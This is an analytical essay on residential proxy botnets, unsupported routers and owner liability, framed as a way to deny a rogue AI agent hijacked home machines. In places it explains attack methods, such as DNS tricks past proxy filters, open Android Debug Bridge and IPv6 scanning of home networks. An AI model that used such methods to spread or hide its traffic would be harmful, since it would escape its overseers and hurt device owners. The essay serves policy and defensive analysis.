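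Other devices are already infected when people buy them. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google and other experts concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong Technology of China, had infected the boxes itself. Google requires Android devices to pass security tests, but Videostrong got around them by loading the malware when a buyer first switched on the box. Google says it has since closed that gap.

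Videostrong sold criminal groups access to the boxes and installed the groups' software on them. Many boxes also downloaded code from commercial proxy services, including NetNut and Honeygain. Honeygain belongs to the Lithuanian company Oxylabs, which did not respond to a request for comment. Investigators found the same malware in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, called the figure of 1.3 million "highly conservative".

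Owners could not have solved this problem by installing updates, because the company responsible for the updates was also infecting the boxes. They could only unplug the box or buy a different one. Owner liability would help if it made people avoid suspicious brands, but penalizing the manufacturer or the shop would address the cause more directly.

The third source is apps that contain proxy code. Proxy companies pay developers to include it, and the user may see a consent screen or nothing at all. Rijo reports that the security firm Spur tested 6,038 smart TV apps and found proxy code in 2,058. A Pac-Man game for Samsung TVs offered players a choice between watching ads and letting the TV carry other people's traffic. If they chose to carry traffic, it continued after they closed the game, until they deleted it. LG and Samsung have since moved to ban such code, as Corrons and Rubín note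 in *Your IP, Their Traffic* (2026).

Removing apps from a store does not necessarily remove the proxy code inside them. Clark and colleagues looked for 1,508 Android apps known to have contained proxy code and found that about 80 percent had disappeared from the app store APKPure. They could analyze current versions of 212, and their software classified roughly two thirds of these as still containing code from the same provider.

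Finally, some people join for money, through programs such as Honeygain that pay them to share unused bandwidth. Many don't seem to know what they are selling. Corrons and Rubín, who work for the antivirus company Gen, report that 17.2 percent of Americans in a survey said they used such an app, but only 8.8 percent of all respondents could correctly identify how residential proxies work. After an explanation, 76.5 percent said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic passing through their homes.

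*Exit Signs* casts further doubt on consent. An earlier paper by some of the same research group, *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator’s Perspective* by Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues, studied these networks as ones that people join voluntarily for a reward. For *Exit Signs*, van Rijswijk-Deij compared the list of relay servers with traffic on a large national network for universities and research institutes, and found exit nodes at about 80 percent of the institutions. Their activity rose and fell with the week and the academic term, which suggests that most were students' and employees' own devices. One laptop is enough to put a university in the 80 percent, so the share of devices involved may be tiny.

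The study also covered a campaign to notify 72 educational institutions, 47 of which responded. Some of the exit nodes had come bundled with other software. Others had spread through synchronized browser profiles, which copy a person's extensions between computers, so someone who installed a proxy extension at home could bring it to work by signing in to a browser there.

The mixture of sources makes it hard to estimate h, the share of an agent's home addresses that comes from hijacked machines. Hacked and factory-infected devices count as hijacked, devices whose owners knowingly run Honeygain do not, and a TV whose owner clicked through a vague consent screen is somewhere in between. Some addresses don't involve a home device. *Monetizing the Last Mile* (Sean S., 2026) describes "ISP proxies", whose addresses belong to real internet providers but whose traffic runs through equipment such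 as data-center servers. Households cannot reduce that supply by securing their homes.

Buterin's wording doesn't cover rented exit nodes, just as it doesn't cover open model servers. A hacker, manufacturer or proxy company put the proxy software on the TV box, perhaps years earlier, so the agent doesn't take over the box itself.

### How Kimwolf got inside homes

A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so an insecure device behind it can go unnoticed for years. An exit node is already behind the router, so if a proxy customer can make it connect to other devices in the home, the router no longer protects them.

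Most proxy companies tried to prevent this by refusing requests for the private addresses that home networks use. Kimwolf's operators got around the check by setting up domain names that looked like ordinary websites but pointed to private addresses. The proxy service accepted the name, and the exit node connected to itself or to another device on the same network.

Many cheap TV boxes leave the factory with a maintenance tool called Android Debug Bridge switched on. Anyone who can reach it gets full control of the box without a password. Kimwolf's operators only had to send a command telling the box to download their malware. Synthient tested exposed Android devices among IPIDEA's exit nodes and found that 67 percent would accept such commands. A box that joined the proxy pool could be infected within minutes.

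The exit node can even be a visitor's device. Krebs on Security gives the example of a houseguest whose phone contains a proxy app. Once the phone joins the Wi-Fi, an attacker can rent it as an exit node, search the home network and infect the family's TV box and digital photo frame, which remain infected after the guest leaves.

By the end of 2025, Kimwolf had more than two million devices. Brundage watched it recover from an attempt to take down its control servers. It grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days by going back through IPIDEA. On December 17, he warned 11 proxy providers. IPIDEA fixed its service on December 28 by blocking access to private networks and to the connections that attackers used most. Oxylabs also made changes, although it said it had seen no sign of Kimwolf on its network.

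A few dozen providers eventually fixed the flaw, cutting off the main route to millions of devices without any action by the owners, most of whom were unaware of the problem. According to Krebs on Security, this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller botnets, whose attacks network operators found far easier to manage. For this kind of attack, the providers' fixes probably worked faster than any incentive aimed at households could have.

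The TV boxes remained insecure, however, and newer botnets called Potassium, Katana and Drifter have found other ways past the blocks. Synthient reports that attempts to infect devices this way are slowly declining, mainly because fewer devices are left to take. Criminals have locked one another out of some devices and accidentally broken others.

Offices face the same risk. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, told Krebs on Security (2026) that someone who knows a company has an exit node on its network can choose that node and start exploring from there. Layer3 Intel's *Residential Proxies Detected on White House Network* (2026) describes how the company bought ordinary access from public proxy services and found its traffic leaving through six addresses on the White House network 236 times in 30 days. Those addresses were available through 28 services to anyone with a few dollars. The company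 did not identify the devices or show that anyone could reach internal systems through them.

### How many exit nodes there are, and who uses them

Estimates of these networks' size vary widely, partly because some count devices and others count addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) puts NetNut at no fewer than two million devices but calls such estimates "extremely challenging". Advertised figures can be far larger, such as the more than 175 million addresses offered in Oxylabs' *Buy Fast Residential Proxies*.

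| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Krebs on Security | TV boxes in XCPE | More than 1.3 million |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Devices in NetNut | At least 2 million |
| Synthient | Devices in Kimwolf | More than 2 million |
| Synthient | Addresses those devices used in a week | About 12 million |
| Infosecurity Magazine | US connections used as proxies | 20 million or more |
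| Bitsight | Exit nodes seen worldwide in 55 days | 53 million |
| Oxylabs | Addresses on offer | More than 175 million |

The two Kimwolf figures help explain the range. Internet providers regularly give homes new addresses, so each infected device appeared at about six addresses in a week. At the same ratio, Oxylabs' 175 million addresses would represent about 29 million devices, not all of them online at once. Adding up different proxy companies' figures would also count many homes twice, because these companies share and resell exit nodes.

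Counting only identifiable software gives a much lower number. Corrons and Rubín found proxy programs on about 56,000 of the American Windows PCs that Gen protects. Their count leaves out TVs, phones, routers and everyone who uses another antivirus program, so it is compatible with an estimate of 20 million US connections but does little to confirm it.

The evidence about who uses the exit nodes is stronger. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google saw more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's exit nodes in one week of January 2026, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The groups used the nodes to enter victims' cloud services and internal systems and to guess passwords. In one week of June, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw 316 "threat clusters" using exit nodes that it suspected were NetNut's.

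The figures of 550 and 316 describe different networks, so they can't be compared to tell whether proxy use declined. Several clusters may turn out to be the same group, and Google can count only the attackers it already tracks. Both figures still show that a large part of the professional hacking world uses these services. An agent looking for home IP addresses would find a market that already serves hundreds of criminal and state groups.

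### Use by AI agents

Companies openly sell residential proxies for AI. Oxylabs offers home IP addresses alongside a browser for AI agents and tools that let agents use its services directly. Firms also use proxies to scrape web pages for data for AI models, and Krebs on Security lists this scraping among the main sources of unwanted proxy traffic.

Synthient accepts that AI brings the proxy industry significant revenue but thinks proxy companies exaggerate its role to improve their image. In the traffic it examined from Popa, a botnet that supplied NetNut and IPIDEA, 41 percent of the targeted domains belonged to video and media sites. Synthient attributes with moderate confidence much of that traffic to scraping, bots and attempts to use stolen passwords. Some of the scraping may still have been for AI, since the target domains don't reveal its purpose.

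Much less is known about criminals who combine proxies with AI agents. Google's counts of threat groups do not separate out those that use agents. Combining the two would be easy, since a group that replaced a script with an agent could keep its proxy account and give the agent the login.

None of these investigations documents an AI agent deciding for itself to rent or hijack a residential proxy. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the agent's target would see a home IP address, and the proxy company would see an account, a payment and some traffic, much as it would with a human customer.

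## Why unsupported routers and insecure devices stay online

A rule that made every new router secure would not fix the routers already in use. Many routers and cameras keep working for years after their makers stop releasing security updates for them, and an agent can use them for as long as they stay connected. How quickly hardening could shrink the supply of hijacked machines therefore depends partly on how long people keep old equipment.

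### From the shop to the second owner

Manufacturers often set support dates for a whole model, regardless of when a customer buys it. Suppose a company launches a router in 2018, sells it until 2021 and issues updates until 2024. A family that buys one at the end of 2021 gets about three years of updates. If the family uses the router until 2030, it runs without support for about the last six years. The family might then sell it online to somebody who doesn't know its age.

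The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers*, a public warning from May 2025, defines an end-of-life device as one that its maker no longer sells or actively supports. Any flaw found after support ends stays unpatched. An update for a newer model can even put the old one at greater risk, because it may point attackers to a flaw that both models share.

As a rough guide, the FBI says routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. Many later models have lost support too.

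Internet scans give some evidence of how long old technology stays in use. In *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, Rye, Levin and Beverly (2026) looked for devices in home networks that respond to unsolicited connections from the internet. At about 18,300 addresses, they could reach a remote-login service that the home's router did not expose on its outside address. About 8,400 of these (46 percent) ran a version of the login program Dropbear from 2012. The devices may be newer, because makers sometimes put old software into new products.

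The same scans found an unusual number of iPhones on iOS 15.8. Apple's iPhone 6s and iPhone 7, introduced in 2015 and 2016, can't run anything newer than iOS 15. Devices that respond to unsolicited requests aren't a representative sample of all devices, so neither finding measures the share of household equipment that has lost support.

### Why owners keep them

A router works just as well the day after its support ends. The antivirus company Bitdefender points out that people rarely remember that routers need updates. Newer models can often update themselves, but an owner who tries to update an old one may find that no new updates are available.

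A router's maker may not know who owns it and has little reason to find out. In Security Magazine's *Research reveals a resurfaced botnet targeting end of life devices*, security consultant John Bambenek says people use devices for much longer than manufacturers want. He blames manufacturers for using security updates as leverage to sell new products, which leaves infected devices for criminals to use.

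Even a hijacking may not prompt the owner to act. The FBI lists overheating, connection problems and unfamiliar changes to the settings as common signs of a hijacked router, but most people would blame the first two on age or the internet provider. Replacing the router would also cost the owner money and take an evening of reconnecting everything in the house, and the benefit would go mostly to strangers.

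Internet providers supplied the routers in many homes and may still own them. The household may then be unable to install updates or change some settings. The provider can do both for many customers at once, but replacing old routers is expensive, and few customers will ask for a replacement while the connection works.

Owners can sometimes harden an old router without replacing it. The FBI reported that a new variant of malware called TheMoon had infected end-of-life routers that had remote administration switched on. This feature allows changes to the router's settings from outside the home. Turning it off takes a few minutes and costs nothing. TheMoon looks for open ports, the numbered entry points for network connections, and sends a command to a vulnerable program. It doesn't need a password, so a stronger one would not have been enough to stop it. Turning off remote administration leaves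 the flaw in that program, so an attacker who reaches the router from inside the home might still be able to use it.

### How fast new devices replace old ones

A simple model gives a sense of how slowly a rule for new devices would work. Suppose that routers last seven years on average, that people retire one seventh of the remaining old stock each year, and that they replace every retired router with one that meets the new rule. If the total number of routers stays the same, the share of old ones after t years is:

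old share = e^(−t/7)

About half the old stock, 49 percent, would still be in use after five years, and 24 percent after ten.

The model assumes that a router's chance of retirement doesn't depend on its age. Real routers wear out, which could make the old stock disappear faster. If every router instead lasted exactly seven years, and people had bought the existing ones at an even pace, the old share would fall in a straight line to 29 percent after five years and zero after seven. The real decline is probably somewhere between the two, but some old routers will likely stay online much longer because people resell them or forget about them.

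Some replacements will also fall outside the rule. A buyer might order a cheap router from a foreign seller who ignores the rule, or buy an old one secondhand. If m is the share of such replacements, the formula becomes:

insecure share = m + (1 − m) × e^(−t/7)

The insecure share can never fall below m, however long the rule has been in force.

| Years after the rule begins | Every router lasts exactly 7 years | Average life of 7 years | Average life of 7 years, 10% of replacements outside the rule |
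|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 29% | 49% | 54% |
| 10 | 0% | 24% | 32% |
| 15 | 0% | 12% | 21% |
| 20 | 0% | 6% | 15% |

In the earlier example, an agent needs ten thousand routers out of a possible ten million. Even if every replacement met the rule, about 570,000 would still be available after 20 years. On this model, the number would not fall to ten thousand for 48 years, though such a simple formula is unreliable that far ahead.

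Rules for new devices also need to cover what happens as those devices age. If makers support each router for five years after its sale and routers last seven years on average, the model implies that the share of routers in use that are past their support dates will eventually settle at 49 percent. Ten years of support would reduce this to 24 percent. Longer support may therefore matter as much as better security at the time of sale.

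### Old routers for rent

In May 2025, the FBI seized the websites of AnyProxy and 5socks, two services that sold access to hijacked routers as proxies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* describes the indictment of three Russians and a Kazakhstani for allegedly running the business. Prosecutors say the botnet infected older wireless routers around the world without their owners' knowledge. Customers paid $9.95 to $110 a month, and prosecutors believe the defendants made more than $46 million. 5socks advertised on its website that it had been working since 2004.

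It also advertised more than 7,000 proxies. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, tracked the botnet for over a year and saw an average of only about 1,000 active routers and other devices a week. Lumen can't see all internet traffic, but its researchers concluded the true number was lower than advertised. More than half of the victims were in the United States.

Black Lotus Labs believes the operators relied on methods that had been around for years and concentrated on devices that were unpatched or past support. An infected device stayed in the botnet for more than a week on average, and popular security tools flagged only about 10 percent of the proxies as malicious.

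A business that needs only about a thousand active devices is unlikely to run short of old routers overall, but it needs them in particular places. A customer who wants an address in Ohio can't use a router in Ecuador, so replacing old routers in one country could make that country's addresses scarcer even if millions of old routers remained elsewhere.

Old routers are only one part of the proxy market. Black Lotus Labs' *Symbiotic parasites* distinguishes large botnets, which generally have millions of addresses, from those with fewer than 40,000. The smaller services consist mostly of infected routers, especially when they let a customer choose a specific address, and the operators of these services tend to look for end-of-life devices. Replacing unsupported routers would therefore hurt the smaller services more than the large botnets made up of TV boxes.

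New campaigns keep appearing. In October 2026, GreyNoise's *skynox7* described one that had turned 143 devices in 34 countries into residential proxies.

### The KV botnet

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, hid the origin of its attacks on American and other targets by sending traffic through home and small-office routers in the KV botnet. In December 2023, a court authorized US authorities to remove the botnet's malware from hundreds of American routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

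Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received updates, according to OCCRP's *US: China’s Hackers Hijack Small Routers to Reach Big Targets*. The authorities could delete the malware and block its communications, but they had no patch to install. They warned that Volt Typhoon or other hackers could infect the cleaned routers again. Danny Adamitis of Black Lotus Labs told SecurityWeek, in *US Gov Disrupts SOHO Router Botnet Used by Chinese APT Volt Typhoon*, that "the only solution is to rip and replace these things".

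Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, from 2026, reports that the botnet's group of devices for carrying hidden traffic became largely defunct after the takedown and the publicity around it. Another group, JDY, searches the internet for machines to attack. It fell to about 650 devices in January 2024 but has since grown to more than 1,500.

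JDY's operators also broadened their choice of equipment, from only two Cisco models, the RV320 and RV325, to devices from at least seven manufacturers, including Ubiquiti, Linksys and the camera maker Hikvision. If every owner of those two Cisco models had replaced them in 2024, the operators would have lost their original devices, but they evidently had others they could hijack.

The hijacked devices help the hackers find more victims before owners can react. Black Lotus Labs saw JDY increase its scans of equipment from the security company Fortinet immediately after a new flaw was announced. An unsupported router in one home can therefore shorten the time a well-run organization has to install an update.

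### When the router stops hiding other devices

A home router protects the devices behind it partly by accident. Under IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, a home usually has one public address for all its devices. The router tracks which device opened each connection and sends the replies to that device, a process called network address translation (NAT). If an outside computer tries to start a connection, the router has no record of a device that asked for it, so it normally drops the request.

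IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, has enough addresses to give every device a public one. A home then needs a firewall to block unexpected connections, but the firewall is turned off on many routers. An internet provider can turn on IPv6 without the customer noticing, which may expose a camera that nobody has touched since it was installed. About half of Google's users already connect over IPv6.

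Rye and colleagues showed that attackers can find devices without searching the whole IPv6 address space, which would take more than 10^27 years at 10,000 addresses a second. They collected the first parts of active addresses by running 34 servers that devices use to set their clocks. They then selected 8.8 million address blocks that probably served homes or small offices, and tried the ten lowest-numbered addresses in each of the 256 smaller networks within every block. The search took about 24 billion attempts, or 28 days at 10,000 a second, and the method is simple enough for a hijacked camera to run.

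The researchers received replies from 14.9 million addresses inside home networks. Many of these addresses probably belonged to the routers themselves. For about six million networks, the researchers could compare the distance to the router's outside address with the distance to an inside one. The distances were equal in 65 percent of cases, which suggests a single device with two addresses. In 17 percent, the inside address was one step farther away. If that proportion held for all 14.9 million, about 2.5 million addresses would be one step behind a router.

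Devices that identify themselves provide better evidence. The researchers found 45,129 HP printers, about 11 times as many as the search engine Shodan had found across the whole IPv4 internet. They also found 4,659 internal addresses for Dahua cameras, more than two thirds of them in Brazil.

An attacker cannot necessarily control every device that answers a scan. The scan found Android Debug Bridge, the maintenance tool that Kimwolf's operators used to infect TV boxes, open at only 277 inside addresses where the router's outside address did not also expose it. The real number could be much larger, because the scan would have missed any TV box that had a higher-numbered address or ignored the researchers' first message. Rye and colleagues know of no botnet of household devices that has yet spread over IPv6.

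This exposure is fairly easy to fix. A router maker can turn on the firewall by default, and an internet provider can require it on the routers it supplies. One software update could then protect every old camera and printer in a home, including those whose makers no longer exist. But this depends on the router still receiving updates and on somebody noticing the problem. When the researchers scanned IPv4 addresses, some network operators complained within four minutes, but the same scans over IPv6 brought no complaints.

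### Removing old equipment by order

Governments can speed up replacement by ordering owners to remove unsupported devices. In February 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to do this in Binding Operational Directive 26-02. The directive covers edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and VPN gateways, which connect an organization's network to the outside world.

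Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies had three months, until May 2026, to find every device on CISA's list of unsupported equipment. They have until February 2027 to remove and replace devices whose support had already ended, and until August 2027 for the remaining devices they identified. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* puts the full program at 24 months, which would end in February 2028.

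If agencies comply, they will get rid of their oldest equipment in a year, whereas under the replacement model only 13 percent of it would be gone by then. But agencies have budgets, technical staff and a superior who can give them orders. The directive does not cover households or private companies, where AnyProxy and Volt Typhoon found their routers.

### Longer support in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, requires manufacturers to handle security flaws for a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life, and the Act's preamble mentions routers among the products that often need longer. Manufacturers must tell buyers the month and year when support ends and, where technically feasible, have the device notify its user when that date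 arrives. These duties address two reasons why people keep unsupported equipment, namely that they can't compare support periods when they buy it and that nobody tells them when support ends.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in products they sold earlier. The duty to provide support begins on December 11, 2027, and covers products already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. If routers last seven years on average, about 49 percent of those in use in Europe when the duty begins would still be in use in December 2032, and 24 percent in December 2037. Many of them may still receive updates for part of that time, but the Act will not require their makers to provide any.

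### The American restrictions on foreign routers

On March 23, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all consumer routers produced abroad to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as an unacceptable national security risk. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026) explains that these routers can't receive new authorizations, but earlier authorizations remain valid.

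Companies can therefore keep importing and selling foreign-made models that the FCC had already authorized. Only a new model or variant needs fresh authorization, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Some manufacturers have also obtained exemptions. Oberoi's *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (2026) reports that ASUS received one that lasts until March 6, 2028, while TP-Link still had none in September. Zyxel and EnGenius also received conditional exemptions for consumer routers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

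None of this removes old routers from homes. The country of manufacture is also a poor guide to whether a router still gets updates. Cisco and NetGear, whose unsupported models made up most of the KV botnet, are both American companies. The restrictions could slow replacement if they make new routers scarcer or more expensive. If the average router's life rose from seven years to eight, the share of old routers in the model after five years would rise from 49 to 54 percent.

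The restrictions also nearly stopped security updates. In October 2025, the FCC barred equipment on the Covered List from the usual procedure for changing an authorized device, and it counts software updates as changes. Adding foreign-made routers to the list would have prevented manufacturers from fixing flaws in routers that Americans already owned, but the FCC waived the ban for routers on the day it listed them, at first only until March 1, 2027.

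On May 8, 2026, the FCC extended the waiver until at least January 1, 2029, and expanded it to cover protective updates that require test results and the FCC's acknowledgement (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver*, 2026). FCC staff plan to recommend adding the exception to the agency's permanent rules. A July notice, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), repeated the 2029 date. A separate one-year waiver lets members of two internet providers' associations modify foreign-made routers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

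The waiver permits updates but does not require them, so a router that lost support in 2024 remains unsupported. If the waiver expired without a replacement, manufacturers would have to stop updating the routers they still support, and a large share of the country's routers could lose support on the same day.

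## Which owners liability would move to secure their machines

Replacing an old router mostly benefits strangers, so a family has little reason to pay for it. The Institute for Law & AI describes the same problem with AI companies, which spend too little on protecting outsiders because outsiders, unlike dissatisfied customers, cannot go to a competitor. Liability would give owners a reason to protect strangers, but the strength of that reason would depend on how likely owners are to have to pay and how much.

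### The owner's calculation

An owner who thinks only about money will harden a machine if the yearly cost is below:

Δp × q × D

Δp is how much hardening lowers the yearly risk of a compromise. q is the chance that, after a compromise, somebody traces harm to the machine and wins a claim. D is the amount a court could collect from the owner.

The figures below are assumptions that show the scale of the incentive. They are not measurements.

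| | Household with an old router | Company with a GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly risk (Δp) | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Chance of a successful claim (q) | 0.1% | 30% |
| Amount the owner would pay (D) | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Value of hardening to the owner | $2.50 a year | $30,000 a year |
| Example of hardening | New router, $80 | Login page, a few hours of staff time |

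A new router would save the family only $17.50 over seven years. It would pay for itself in one year only if q were 3.2 percent, 32 times the assumed figure. Turning off remote administration is free, so saving even $2.50 a year might justify it, but only if the family knew the setting existed.

A company with GPU servers has a far stronger incentive to secure its machines than a household with a router, and doing so costs the company little. Liability would therefore do more to protect compute than to reduce the supply of cheap home internet addresses. In the formula for the agent's losses, a is the share of machines whose owners respond to liability. It could be substantial for GPU servers but close to zero for household routers.

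The company's figure depends heavily on what the law covers. A 30 percent chance of a successful claim is plausible only if owners have to pay for ordinary harm, such as a ransomware attack launched from their server. Buterin's rule would apply only to catastrophes, so if one hijacking in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the value of hardening would drop from $30,000 a year to $30. For a company that stood to lose $1 billion, hardening would still be worth $3,000 a year, enough to pay for a login page but not for a security team.

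The calculation also assumes that owners know about their weaknesses. The owner of the thousand-machine Ray cluster left it open even though a 1 percent yearly risk of losing $3 million worth of computing power was already an expected loss of $30,000 a year, as much as the liability in the example. Liability could make managers look for such mistakes, but a warning might have been enough to get this one fixed.

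### Households in France and Germany

France already penalizes households that fail to secure their internet connections. Subscribers must make sure nobody uses their connection to pirate films, music or other protected works. Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* describes how the media regulator Arcom enforces this duty. Arcom sends a warning after the first recorded infringement and another if a second follows within six months. After a third infringement, it can refer the subscriber to a prosecutor. The offense includes leaving Wi-Fi open to a neighbor who pirates, and the maximum fine is €1,500, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Survey shows French graduated response fights online copyright infringement efficiently* (2018).

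Few cases end in a fine. Arcom's *Lutte contre le piratage de contenus sportifs et culturels* (2024) reports 137,578 first warnings in 2023, 1,526 referrals to prosecutors and 232 known penalties, with fines of €90 to €1,000. Penalties equalled about 0.17 percent of first warnings, though some came from earlier years' warnings. This is close to the 0.1 percent in the household example, even though it counts only subscribers whom Arcom had already identified. Rights holders filed about 2.6 million reports that year, or roughly 11,000 for each penalty.

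Even so, Arcom says that 75 percent of subscribers do not reoffend after each stage. A letter addressed to the household may be more persuasive than a small chance of a fine. But many recipients had probably pirated something themselves and only had to stop, which is easier than finding an intruder in a router. Others may have switched to other forms of piracy, since the scheme monitors only peer-to-peer sharing. The Assemblée nationale (2025) notes that the scheme's effect is now limited because peer-to-peer sharing has declined sharply.

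Authorities can send warnings on this scale. France sent more than 13.5 million between 2009 and 2022, according to Arcom's *Protection de la création et des contenus sportifs* (2023). But privacy law restricts what authorities can do next. On April 30, 2026, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that Arcom may not link the same subscriber to pirated works a third time without approval from a court or independent body. Investigators could probably get approval much more easily after a catastrophe than after an illegal download, so this kind of limit would mainly hinder a liability rule for minor harm.

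A German case shows how little a court may expect of a household. *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* (Schweda, 2010) describes how someone shared a song over a man's Wi-Fi while he was on vacation. The man had never changed the router's factory password. The Federal Court of Justice granted an injunction against him but no damages. It expected him to take the security measures that were normal for households when he bought the router, but not to keep up with the latest technology. Under a similar standard, a family whose router was secure when new might owe nothing for keeping it after support ended.

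The risk of legal trouble still seems to have changed behavior in Germany, though often by discouraging people from sharing Wi-Fi at all. The internet industry association eco (2014) counted about a million public hotspots, but only 15,000 were open to everyone without registration. It attributed this partly to small businesses' and private individuals' fear of liability. But the association was lobbying for a change in the law, and Queder, Angenendt and Wernick (2017), in *Bedeutung und Entwicklungsperspektiven von öffentlichen WLAN-Netzen in Deutschland*, point out that telecom companies' product choices also affected the number of hotspots.

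Some companies sold cafés a service that would take over their liability. They routed guests' traffic through an internet address registered to themselves, so that any complaint would reach them instead of the café. Queder and colleagues describe this as a central selling point. Some of these services also separated the guest network from the café's own, which improves security, but the rerouting only changed who would receive the complaint. According to Bird & Bird's *German Federal Court rules no liability for open WLAN operators*, rights holders can no longer claim damages or costs from Wi-Fi operators, although operators may still have to take measures such as setting a password.

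### Owners whom the rule would miss

A court might excuse the buyers of XCPE TV boxes because the manufacturer was responsible for the infection. If it held them liable, it would punish them for trusting a product a shop sold them.

People who sell their bandwidth can stop the traffic by deleting an app, but Buterin's wording doesn't cover them. A legislator could hold them liable for traffic they knowingly let through, which would arguably be fairer than holding the victim of a hack liable.

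Other owners live beyond the reach of the courts that would enforce the rule. If an agent spread across four countries, as in Palisade's experiment, one country's rule would give owners in the other three little reason to secure their machines. Large cloud companies are easier to reach because they often have offices and assets in many countries.

Liability is a weak incentive for owners with little money, because they can lose only what they have. If a court could collect only $2,000 from the family in the example, a new router would be worth 10 cents a year to them. A small company with one expensive GPU server could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe. Even a rich company's incentive stops growing once the likely damages exceed its assets.

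An owner's incentive to harden a machine also depends on how many machines an attack uses and how courts divide the damages. If 100,000 router owners split $1 billion in damages equally, each would owe $10,000, and hardening would be worth 50 cents a year to each of them. If a court instead let victims collect the whole amount from any owner, they would sue the richest ones. Those owners would have a much stronger incentive to harden their machines, while most households could expect never to be sued.

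### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance can turn a remote risk into a yearly bill that depends on how careful the owner is. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points to car insurers, which advise customers on driving and offer discounts for doing it safely. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI insurers could also tie premiums to safety standards, and they expect companies that insure AI developers against cyberattacks to develop better ways of measuring the risk.

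An insurer that priced the GPU company's risk accurately could offer a discount of up to $30,000 a year for having a login page. The insurer could check for the page from outside the company's network, much as researchers find open Ollama and Ray servers. Even a manager who had never heard of the danger would then see its cost in the budget.

For the family, an accurate discount would be only $2.50, probably less than an insurer would spend on checking the router. Adding the same small charge to every home insurance policy would be simpler, but the family would then have no financial reason to replace the router, because the insurer would pay for any harm and the premium would stay the same. This problem, which economists call moral hazard, would also affect the GPU company if its insurer ignored security, though a large deductible would preserve some of the company's incentive to secure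 its machines.

Compulsory insurance could help when owners cannot pay damages. The insurer could compensate victims and charge more to cover dangerous equipment. Weil and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for some AI applications, but extending it to every household with a router would be expensive to administer. They also warn that AI catastrophes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which may be more than insurers can cover. If a policy excluded such losses, the owner would still be liable for them, but the insurer would have no reason to ask about precautions against them.

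### What companies did when the rules changed

No study has tested liability for harm that a hijacked machine does to strangers. The closest large study concerns a 2002 California law that required companies to tell customers about data breaches and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) examines whether the threat of disclosure made companies update the software that runs their websites.

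Murciano-Goroff collected data on 213,810 American companies from the Internet Archive, whose saved copies of websites include technical details that can show the server software's version. The study compared companies based in California with those elsewhere, before and after the law. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so software age is a useful measure of security.

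The law made Californian companies' software only 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer. In one estimate, the difference was about ten days, on software that was about 19 months old on average. Larger companies responded more strongly, and the thousand most popular websites moved to software about a month newer. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because many companies outside California had Californian customers and so also had to obey the law.

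The result is discouraging for owner liability, since a ten-day improvement would hardly hinder an agent looking for old flaws. But owner liability might cost companies much more than California's requirement to announce a breach, because it could make them pay for the damage. The study also doesn't show how households would respond. They have no IT staff and are less likely to hear about a new law, so their response could be even weaker.

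A 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, which Murciano-Goroff describes, is more encouraging. Organizations encrypted more of their data in states whose disclosure laws made an exception for encrypted data. A liability rule could similarly protect any owner who took a few specified steps, such as requiring a login and replacing unsupported equipment. Owners would then know what to do and have less reason to spend money on measures that look impressive in court but don't stop an agent.

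Lawmakers also expected disclosure to drive customers away from careless companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this using the 2014 theft of 56 million card numbers from the hardware chain Home Depot. They compared 188 stores that had a competing Lowe's within three miles, where angry customers could switch more easily, with 114 that did not. They found no evidence that the stores with a competitor lost revenue. Their estimate for sales is imprecise, but the one for customer visits is more precise and probably rules out a difference of more than about 7 percent. If customers don't punish a company for losing their own card numbers, they are even less likely to punish it for harm to strangers, so more of the incentive to secure machines would have to come from liability.

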